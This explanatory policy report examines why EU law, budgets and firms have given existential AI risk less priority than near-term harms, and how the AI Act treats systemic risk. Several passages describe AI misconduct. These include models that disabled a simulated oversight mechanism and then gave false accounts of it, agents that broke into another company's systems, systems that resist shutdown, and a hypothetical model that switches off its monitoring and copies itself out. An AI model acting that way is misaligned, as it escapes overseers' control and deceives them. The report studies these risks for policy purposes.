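# Why existential risk from AI has ranked below near-term concerns in EU policy and business

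## What existential risk means and how priority can be measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and cybernetics, both raised the worry in the middle of the twentieth century. For much of the past decade, institutions and companies in the European Union (EU) mostly discussed AI as a source of growth and a cause of discrimination, privacy loss and fraud, and seldom as a threat to humanity's survival. This has begun to change. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, now requires providers of the most capable models to manage "systemic risk", a category that includes loss of control over an AI system. Whether existential risk still ranks low depends on how one defines "existential" and "priority".

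### Existential, catastrophic and near-term

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). The theft of a car is personal in scope and endurable in severity. An existential risk is crushing in severity and affects all, or almost all, future generations. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves explains that extinction has to be premature to qualify, because humanity will die out eventually in any case, at the latest with the heat death of the universe.

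A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a very large scale, from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why recovery matters so much. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent the rest of human history.

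An AI system that escaped human control and caused human extinction would be an existential catastrophe. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. A teenager whose classmates share an AI-generated nude picture of her suffers a near-term harm, meaning one that AI already causes or could soon cause with existing systems.

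In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both those who raise the alarm and their critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential" for extinction. That definition is simpler, but it excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future, as they do in some of the more plausible AI scenarios.

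The definition also implies a claim about priority, which is the source of much of the disagreement. Bostrom assumes that Earth could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a factor of 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. By that arithmetic, almost nothing a government does today is worth as much. *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this reasoning, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that the definition puts even genocide in a lesser category.

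In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticise the calculation itself. They argue that its probabilities are personal judgements about unprecedented events, not observed frequencies. It also leaves out rights, which in their view no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh. And it gives more weight to dangers with short, easily modelled causes than to those with long causal chains, such as rights violations that erode democracy until a society can no longer coordinate against any threat.

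These are good objections to the arithmetic but weaker objections to caring about extinction, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough to care if the probability were more than negligible. Müller and Spielkamp themselves say they take long-term risks seriously but object to letting them override everything else.

Existential risk can lose priority to either the near-term benefits of AI or its near-term harms, so the two need to be distinguished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, gives typical productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. It also documents the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery. A government that subsidises data centres and one that restricts biased hiring software are both focusing on the near term, though they may agree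 on little else. The same application often produces both a benefit and a harm. For example, software that speeds up a translator's work also reduces the demand for translators.

### How AI could lead to catastrophe

Misuse requires the fewest assumptions. Someone who wants to kill a great many people but lacks the expertise could get it from an AI model, and could get some of the material through ever cheaper gene synthesis. Swoboda and colleagues point to a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used drug-discovery software to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Nobody knows how much the practical difficulties of obtaining and handling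 materials still hold attackers back. Such a disaster would more probably be catastrophic than existential, since killing everyone is much harder than killing millions.

Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, takes more steps:

1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so they give the system a goal that only approximates it.
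2. More resources help with almost any goal, and a shutdown hinders almost any goal. A capable system therefore tends to seek resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its goal is. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
3. The system improves its own abilities, perhaps quickly, until it outstrips the people who supervise it.
4. Those people notice that it is doing something they did not intend and try to correct it. The system resists, with better planning and persuasion than theirs.

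Each step is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must all hold for a loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it with the access to do so. Researchers have seen small versions of the first two. They trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Other models, instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. Both results come from laboratories, and sceptics hold that AI will never acquire all the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

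The two camps seem to differ mostly in what they predict. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) broke down the arguments of guests on a popular interview podcast and found that disputes about existential risk arose mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but if the finding holds more widely, evidence could change how much priority people give the risk, which would be unlikely if they simply held different values.

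Humans could lose influence gradually without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI came to do most work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that did not. Wages would shrink, and so would people's power to steer the economy by buying, striking or boycotting. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens, while the companies earning those profits could spend them on shaping policy. People might remain comfortable but lose their say. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses would also outbid them for land and energy, and some people could no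 longer afford what they need to survive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers. The two need different remedies. For the passive kind, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work after the technology is developed, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's basic needs are met. This is ordinary social and labour policy, in which European governments have long experience.

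Assessments of how close existing systems are to any of this go out of date quickly, so a claim that current systems cannot do it needs a date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that systems of that time could not cause loss of control because agents failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. It also recorded that the length of task an agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures this length, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours of skilled human work were unreliable because its test tasks no longer sufficed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke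 into another company's systems. Nothing so far shows that an AI system could permanently prevent people from regaining control.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on existential risk focuses on a single catastrophic event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

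Her illustration is set in 2040, when fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible. Insecure household devices are used in cyberattacks, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People usually treat these harms as AI ethics problems, and none is existential on its own. Then an AI-driven attack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation turns the blackouts into civil unrest, and governments busy with their own crises slide into war.

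Such a collapse may not be an existential catastrophe, since civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This explains why a collapse would spread, but does much less to show that nobody could rebuild afterwards. The pandemic is also an awkward example, since economies recovered from it.

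Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a different gap in both her scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues, which is that the feedback loops only make matters worse. People in these scenarios hardly organise, strike or vote against what is happening to them, even though societies have resisted earlier technologies in these ways. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that pressure in one domain weakens resistance in the others, as when companies use economic power to influence the state that might have restrained them. The AI Act is an example of the pushback Jedlička has in mind, so Europe is a reasonable place to test the two views.

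The accumulative hypothesis complicates the charge that the EU has neglected existential risk. If it is correct, rules on surveillance, manipulation or discrimination may also lower existential risk, even if their drafters did not intend this. If the hypothesis is applied too broadly, though, every consumer-protection rule would count as existential-risk policy and the charge would be impossible to test. Kasirzadeh offers a way to decide which rules count. She argues that decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI development, somewhat like nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative risk calls for a network of sector regulators who share data and watch for combined effects nearing a threshold, as financial supervisors do. A rule that deals with one harm in isolation provides neither kind of oversight, even if it is useful for other reasons.

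### Who sets priorities

Four EU bodies matter most here. The European Commission proposes laws, runs most EU spending programmes and oversees how member states apply the rules. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend those proposals, and both must normally agree before a law passes. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, such as software for hiring. The Commission therefore has most of the responsibility for the models that raise existential concerns, while national authorities do much of the work on discrimination.

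Companies differ just as much. Frontier developers train the most capable models and have the greatest influence over what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Most of them are American or Chinese, and Mistral in France is the best-known European contender. Far more European firms, such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers, only use AI. They can hardly redesign a model, but they decide what it can access. An agent with access to cloud computing and permission to run code has many more ways to do lasting damage than a chatbot that answers customers. User firms therefore control part of the third condition for loss of control, even if their managers see AI mainly as a matter of productivity and legal liability. Trade associations speak for both kinds of company when laws are being negotiated, and an association's position need not match the view of any single member.

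### Four measures of priority

"Priority" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Measure | What counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in speeches and documents | How often and how prominently leaders, strategies and company reports name the issue | Words cost little and may change nothing |
| Binding duties | Legal obligations that a named party must meet | A duty can be vague, or start years after its adoption |
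| Money and staff | Budgets, research grants and posts | One team may work on several risks at once |
| Enforcement | Information requests, inspections, orders and fines | Authorities can act only on duties already in force, and quiet corrections leave little trace |

The measures can differ widely, as they did for severe risk from frontier models, which ranked high among developers by the first measure but low in most of the world by the second. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such risk management as still largely voluntary, with only a few regulatory regimes beginning to turn parts of it into law.

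Müller and Spielkamp complain that long-term risk attracts outsized resources, and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American funder, directed to AI safety research. Others complain that European policy neglects long-term risk. Both complaints can be right, because American grants are not evidence of how the Commission spends its budget, what duties EU law imposes or what European boards discuss.

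## Theories of why extreme risks receive little attention

Governments were slow to prepare for rare disasters long before AI became a concern. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner asked why so few countries had taken precautions. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, supposed that such a wave comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning systems, public education and better emergency services would probably have cost less than a loss of that size. Moving people away from the coast would have saved more lives, but in most places it would have cost too much. On this view, a government neglects a risk only when it fails to take precautions that are worth their cost.

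Seven theories of why extreme risks receive little attention could also explain the neglect of existential risk from AI in Europe. Researchers developed most of them to explain responses to floods, earthquakes and climate change, often using American evidence, so their application to European AI policy is a hypothesis. The theories are compatible, and more than one is probably true.

### Evidence standards favour documented harms

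A regulator who wants to restrict a product usually has to show that it does damage. Biased hiring software leaves rejected applicants, complaints and data that an auditor can examine. AI has never caused an extinction, so regulators have no past examples to cite. Officials who cared equally about both problems would still find it much easier to build a case against biased hiring software.

Regulatory procedure can further reduce the attention that extreme risks receive. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a proposal to reform American regulation, points out that the White House office that reviews new rules applies cost-benefit analysis to agencies' proposals but never to their decisions to propose nothing. For catastrophic risks, the decision not to act is often the most important one. The European Commission's impact assessments also accompany proposals, so a risk goes unassessed if nobody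 drafts a proposal to address it.

Past statistics are also a poor guide when conditions change. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Posner's 2004 book on catastrophe, gives the example of air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Historical figures made flying look much safer than driving, but a reasonable person could believe that aviation had entered a new era in which those figures no longer applied.

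In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman explained why more data may not solve the problem. Extreme events rarely appear in a sample, so data provide much information about ordinary outcomes and very little about extreme ones. An analyst who accounts for this uncertainty gets a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

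Expected loss depends on how quickly probability falls as damage grows. For example, if damage ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, each step up the scale adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the analyst can safely ignore damage beyond some point. If it is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. In what he called the dismal theorem, Weitzman proved more generally that the expected loss has no upper limit under certain assumptions about uncertainty and aversion to risk. He concluded that economists could not in good conscience treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero.

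Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only under very strong assumptions, either a very fat tail or a very high aversion to risk. It also implies that humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. The theorem also leaves out policies, and if nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect what a government does.

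Nordhaus offers a more practical test, using the example of building codes. Planners decide how far from a fault line people may build by considering the worst earthquake in a century, then rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes. Regulators could likewise check whether the precautions they would require of an AI developer keep changing as they consider less likely failures. Nordhaus agrees that extreme events sometimes matter enormously, so neither economist defends ignoring them by default.

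Missing evidence cannot fully explain why extreme risks are neglected, because governments also neglect extreme risks that experts have measured. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) cites the flood that devastated New Orleans in 2005. Its estimated probability was 0.33 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent over thirty years, yet the city was unprepared. Conversely, the EU sometimes acts on little evidence of harm. Its treaties make precaution a principle of environmental policy, and it requires companies to get authorisation before selling genetically modified crops.

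People can also use numbers to justify a choice they made on other grounds. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviewed Posner's calculation for a particle accelerator that had a remote chance of destroying the Earth. Posner valued the accelerator's net benefits at $400 million and the risk at $500 million, so it failed the test. With a different laboratory's estimate of the probability, the risk fell to $10 million and the accelerator passed.

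### The EU's powers centre on the single market

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to make the single market work. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. An official who wants an EU rule on AI therefore does best to describe the problem as a barrier to trade or an unsafe product. That description fits a recruitment tool sold in 27 countries better than a threat to human survival. The division of powers also keeps much of the relevant expertise outside the EU institutions, since intelligence services and armed forces answer to national governments.

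The explanation based on the EU's limited powers comes from the treaties, not from a tested theory of politics. Its main weakness is that Article 114 allows more than it seems to. Under the article, the Commission must aim for a high level of health and safety protection in its proposals and take account of new scientific facts. The AI Act rests largely on Article 114, and the Act's duties on systemic risk extend to loss of control. The EU's limited powers may have influenced which problems officials noticed and how they described them, but they did not prevent rules on extreme risks.

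The EU's limited powers over security also cannot explain why national governments neglected extreme risks. French and German ministries do have security powers, so if a lack of powers were the main cause, they should have been working on loss of control over AI while the EU worked on rules for hiring software.

### Europe gains from adoption but shares the benefits of safety

Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one country's protection does not reduce another's. If a laboratory in Belgium finds a way to keep advanced AI under control, Brazil is safer too. The gains from using AI, however, mostly stay with the user. A bank in Milan that drafts its letters with an American model keeps the savings without having paid to develop the model.

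Suppose €100 million of safety research would prevent €1 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over the world's population. The EU has about 450 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 5.5 per cent, so its share of the benefit is about €55 million. If it pays for the research alone, it loses about €45 million, even though the benefit to the world is ten times the cost. Belgium's share of the benefit would be little more than €1 million.

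Posner's *Coping with catastrophic risks*, in Project Syndicate, describes how poorer and smaller countries can delay in the hope that richer and larger ones will pay. The richer countries can hesitate too, because paying would reward the others for waiting.

But the temptation to free-ride disappears if the danger is large enough. In the example, the EU gains by acting alone once the worldwide benefit exceeds about 18 times the cost. Anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility and that cheap precautions could reduce it would expect returns well above that. Free-riding can keep Europe from acting only if Europeans also think the risk is fairly small or that their precautions would do little.

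Europe's reliance on foreign models could lead to stricter rules, because American and Chinese developers would bear most of the cost of complying while Europeans would get part of the added safety. A purely self-interested EU would regulate foreign developers readily but spend little on safety research. It would hold back on regulation mainly if it feared that developers would withhold their models from Europe or hoped to build frontier developers of its own. The public-good argument therefore explains small research budgets better than it explains lenient laws.

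### Firms cannot pay for the worst damage

Companies face a similar mismatch because limited liability means that a firm's owners can lose no more than they have invested. For example, a hypothetical firm worth €10 billion could earn €1 billion from a project that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing €10 trillion of damage.

| | The firm | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the project | €1 billion | €1 billion |
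| Loss if disaster strikes | €10 billion, everything the firm has | €10 trillion |
| Expected loss (0.1 per cent of that) | €10 million | €10 billion |
| Expected result | gain of €990 million | loss of €9 billion |

Going ahead would still be in the firm's interest if the danger were much greater, because its expected loss reaches €1 billion only when the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent. For society, the project stops being worthwhile at 0.01 per cent. If the chance is between those two figures, the project is profitable for the firm but harmful to everyone else.

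Stricter liability would not make a firm pay for all the damage, since no court can collect more than the firm owns. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but insurers also have limited funds. *Economics of catastrophes* similarly argues that neither insurance nor a liability system would have worked against nuclear war. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. That leaves rules that apply before the damage occurs, such as safety tests, licences or a requirement to hold more capital.

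Where regulation is weak, competition can push firms to take more risks. The Becker-Posner Blog (2010) noted that lax regulation encourages companies to adopt riskier business models, because lenders earn more interest on riskier loans and underwater drilling companies save money by spending less on safety.

The calculation leaves out other motives. Executives and their families would also die in an extinction, and many employees care about how their work affects other people. It also assumes that the firm knows the probability, but its managers may sincerely believe that the risk is zero. And it applies mainly to frontier developers, of which Europe has few, and not to organisations such as a hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments. Most importantly, limited liability explains why firms might underinvest in safety, but it doesn't explain why governments would let them, and if anything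 it gives governments a reason to intervene.

### Politicians and managers have short horizons

Politicians must fund precautions now, but the benefits may arrive after they have left office. The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011) quotes Posner on the earthquake that struck Japan that year. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and a politician looks five years ahead, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it will not happen in that time. The politician would then have raised taxes or cut services for no visible benefit. The Becker-Posner Blog observed that managers are in much the same position, since the chance of such a disaster is only about 10 per cent even over ten years. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has even less reason to spend money on precautions.

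Voters may reinforce the neglect of extreme risks. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election results. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet it estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

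Other researchers think this underrates voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found more public interest in preparedness than legislators tend to assume. Both findings could be correct. People may support flood defences but give politicians no credit for them, because they don't notice a flood that never reaches their homes.

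*Getting around to disaster prevention*, an article in Maclean's, quotes Posner's view that people put off prevention more readily when they think they can repair the damage afterwards. Many near-term harms from AI can be repaired. For example, an agency can reopen a wrongly refused benefit claim and compensate the applicant. Officials who are used to repairing damage may fail to notice that they could not repair an existential catastrophe.

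The EU's record counts against a simple version of the theory that politicians neglect extreme risks because their terms are short. Its members have made climate neutrality by 2050 a legal target, with a deadline long after the terms of those who voted for it end. Commissioners do not stand for election. Short terms also matter less the sooner the danger might come, because someone who expects dangerous AI within five years expects it within about one term of office.

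### Interest groups and experts compete for attention

Officials cannot deal with every problem at once. Posner argues in his Project Syndicate article that they ignore risks below a high threshold of attention, and organised groups compete to raise their own concerns above it. Companies that sell or use AI have reason to talk about growth. Civil-rights organisations represent people whom AI systems have already harmed, but the people who would die in a future catastrophe are not organised as a group.

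Experts also compete over which risks get attention. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner complained that lawyers and most social scientists were doing little to help control catastrophic risks, although scientists could not design the necessary measures alone. A ministry full of lawyers can use statutes, precedents and courts to deal with discrimination, but will have few tools for an AI system that resists shutdown. Advisers who study such systems may overlook discrimination.

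In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as a disaster, that upsets the established order of concerns. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains that such an event can reveal overlooked harms, mobilise groups and open a "window of opportunity" for new policy. The idea comes from John Kingdon, who thought that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood come together. The event supplies the problem, so it does most to change policy when somebody already has a solution.

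*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated their policy field. Groups then often tried to expand the issue or contain it. If an AI agent disabled a hospital network, safety researchers might present the accident as an early loss of control, the supplier might blame a badly configured server, and patients' lawyers might use it to demand stricter product liability. The same accident could lead to rules on frontier models, better cybersecurity or easier compensation claims.

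Existential risk is at a disadvantage in attracting attention because no parliament would meet after an existential catastrophe to learn from it. Legislators can learn only from smaller incidents, and people can always dispute whether those are signs of something worse. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never produce a sudden event. Fraud and discrimination, by contrast, continually produce new victims.

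Explanations based on interests can fit any outcome, because whichever side prevails can be called the stronger one afterwards. It is also easy to misjudge what a group stands to gain. Posner, for example, accepted the claim that climate scientists exaggerate the danger to win research money. Parson replied that researchers who wanted money would do better to say that the danger was still uncertain and needed more study. The same caution applies to the suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, or that their critics play it down to protect their own funding. A convincing case needs evidence of who asked for what and whether the decision changed as a result.

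### Decision-makers may have judged the risk to be small

Europeans may have given existential risk from AI little attention because they considered it and found it unlikely. Some of the writers who complained most about the neglect of catastrophic risks made the same judgement. According to Parson, Posner's 2004 book set aside superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other nightmare scenarios, but felt that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change. He admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

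Judgements about extreme risks can go out of date. The economist Martin Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about climate change, partly because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, whereas nobody has seen the planet respond to so much greenhouse gas so quickly. By that standard, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like an asteroid, since there is no record of machines that outperform people at most tasks.

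Informed people still disagree about existential risk from AI. Koçak and colleagues counted 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about it in the podcast interviews they studied. They compared an optimist, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, with a pessimist, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current technology can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. An official who shares LeCun's forecasts has little reason to make existential risk a priority.

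Posner tried to infer what governments believe about a risk from what they spend on it. His method, inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides annual spending on a risk by the loss it would cause, which gives the annual probability that would justify the spending. The United States spent about $4 million a year on asteroids, and he estimated that one two kilometres wide would do $3 quadrillion of damage. Spending so little makes sense only if the annual chance of a collision is around 1 in 800 million, but the scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that the government should spend more.

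Spending on a risk is a poor measure of how likely officials think it is because, as Parson pointed out, if spending cannot reduce a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however likely the disaster. A small budget for AI safety could therefore mean that officials think the danger is remote, that they doubt money would help, or that they have never thought about it. If they had considered the risk and judged it small, there should be some trace of this, such as a study, an estimate or a stated reason for rejecting the concern. Even a precaution against an unlikely disaster may be worth its cost if the possible loss is large enough.

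### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence standards | Officials act once tests or incidents document a danger | They ignore documented extreme risks but restrict other technologies on thin evidence |
| Limited EU powers | National security bodies work on loss of control while EU bodies treat AI as a product | National governments neglect it just as much |
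| Public good | European governments pay for safety when others agree to pay too | They fund costly safety work alone |
| Limited liability | Firms take more care when they must hold capital or insurance against large losses | Such requirements make no difference |
| Short horizons | Support for precautions weakens as elections or bonus decisions approach | The same leaders accept large costs for other distant benefits |
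| Interests and experts | Drafts change after particular groups gain access | Drafts stay the same whoever takes part |
| Judged to be small | Records contain estimates that change with new evidence | Records contain no estimate, or officials call the risk large and still do little |

Some of these predictions overlap. If attention to loss of control grew after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the cause could have been better evidence, a focusing event or a revised judgement of the risk. Timing can help to tell these apart. If officials were revising their judgement, their attention should have risen with measured capabilities, even before the break-in. If the break-in acted as a focusing event, attention should have jumped afterwards, and it may fade unless someone had a policy ready.

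## What EU laws, strategies and budgets cover

The EU's laws and spending plans are public and dated, so they are the easiest evidence to check these explanations against. The main text is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. It covers near-term harms in more places and in more detail than extreme risks. Yet its duties on the most capable models took effect in August 2025, more than two years before its duties on hiring software will take effect.

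### Bans and high-risk uses

The Act sorts most AI by what people use it for. Article 5 bans ten practices (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For example, nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, or that predicts from personality alone that someone will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In 2026, legislators added two bans, one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material and one on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

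All ten bans protect people from systems that manipulate, misjudge, watch or expose them. None prohibits a company from building a model with particular dangerous abilities or releasing one it cannot control.

High-risk systems come below the bans, and companies may sell them if they meet certain requirements. Some are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as cars and medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes these stand-alone systems as primarily a risk to fundamental rights, citing tools for hiring, detecting exam fraud and predicting crimes. Annex III also covers critical infrastructure, where a failure could do damage on a much larger scale.

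Sorting AI by use works badly for loss of control, because no company sells a system for the purpose of resisting shutdown, and a model that did resist would be dangerous whatever it was used for. According to *The EU AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, legislators faced a related problem when they noticed that systems such as ChatGPT have no single intended purpose. They therefore added separate rules for the underlying models.

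### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads job applications and gives recruiters a list of the five best candidates. Under the Act, four things have to happen:

1. The company works out whether its program is high-risk. Annex III includes AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and worked examples from the European Commission put rankings like this one in that category even when recruiters can override them. A program that only organises CVs in a searchable database is exempt. One that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the category.
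2. The company sets up a risk-management system, checks the quality of its data, writes technical documentation, and builds in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the program. It also has to make the program accurate and secure. In this case, the most obvious risk is that the rankings put women or disabled applicants at a disadvantage.
3. Before selling the program, the company assesses itself. The procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, has it verify its own quality management, compare its documentation with the legal requirements, and check its design process. No outside certifier takes part.
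4. Once the program is on sale, a national market surveillance authority can check whether it complies.

The company must do all this from 2 December 2027, a date that the compliance-software firm Dastra lists alongside the original one of 2 August 2026. Applicants already have some protection, because EU law on discrimination and data protection applies to hiring. No comparable body of older law covers loss of control.

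### How the Act defines systemic risk

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The definition, which the Commission's online edition of the Act gives in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three parts:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
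- It must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

Human extinction caused by an AI model would meet this definition of systemic risk. Racial bias that a leading model passed on to thousands of products might also meet it, so the category is much broader than catastrophic risk.

The definition of systemic risk is narrow in that it covers only risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It leaves out the scenario in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which many ordinary systems together weaken society. Providers also assess one model at a time, so the definition makes none of them responsible for adding up the effects of all the others.

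The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but create no duties, come closer to the language of existential risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. But the largest damage it describes is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, field of activity or community. Neither the definition nor the recital mentions extinction, but the recital's list is explicitly incomplete, so a provider could not use this omission as a reason to ignore the danger.

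Regulators also need to know which models to examine. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would do that many in less than twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

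Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. But it is crude, because better algorithms produce equally capable models with fewer operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111* therefore calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding tests of ability. CFG called the EU's threshold the most ambitious at the time, because a US executive order had set one ten times higher.

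### A frontier model that might evade control

Suppose a developer trains a model with more computing power than the threshold and finds that it sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The developer's legal duties are in Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has put online. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer must:

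- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 doesn't explain how providers should meet these duties. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary EU document from July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, is among the best-known AI researchers to warn of existential risk.

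A developer that follows the Code writes a framework for managing systemic risks. It confirms the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. During development it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. If the monitoring failure shows up in one of these tests, the developer has to look more closely.

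Before releasing a model, the developer must carry out a full assessment. It identifies the model's risks and writes scenarios for each, such as the model disabling its monitoring and then copying itself to an outside server. It tests the model, searches for relevant research and past incidents, estimates the risk, and then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

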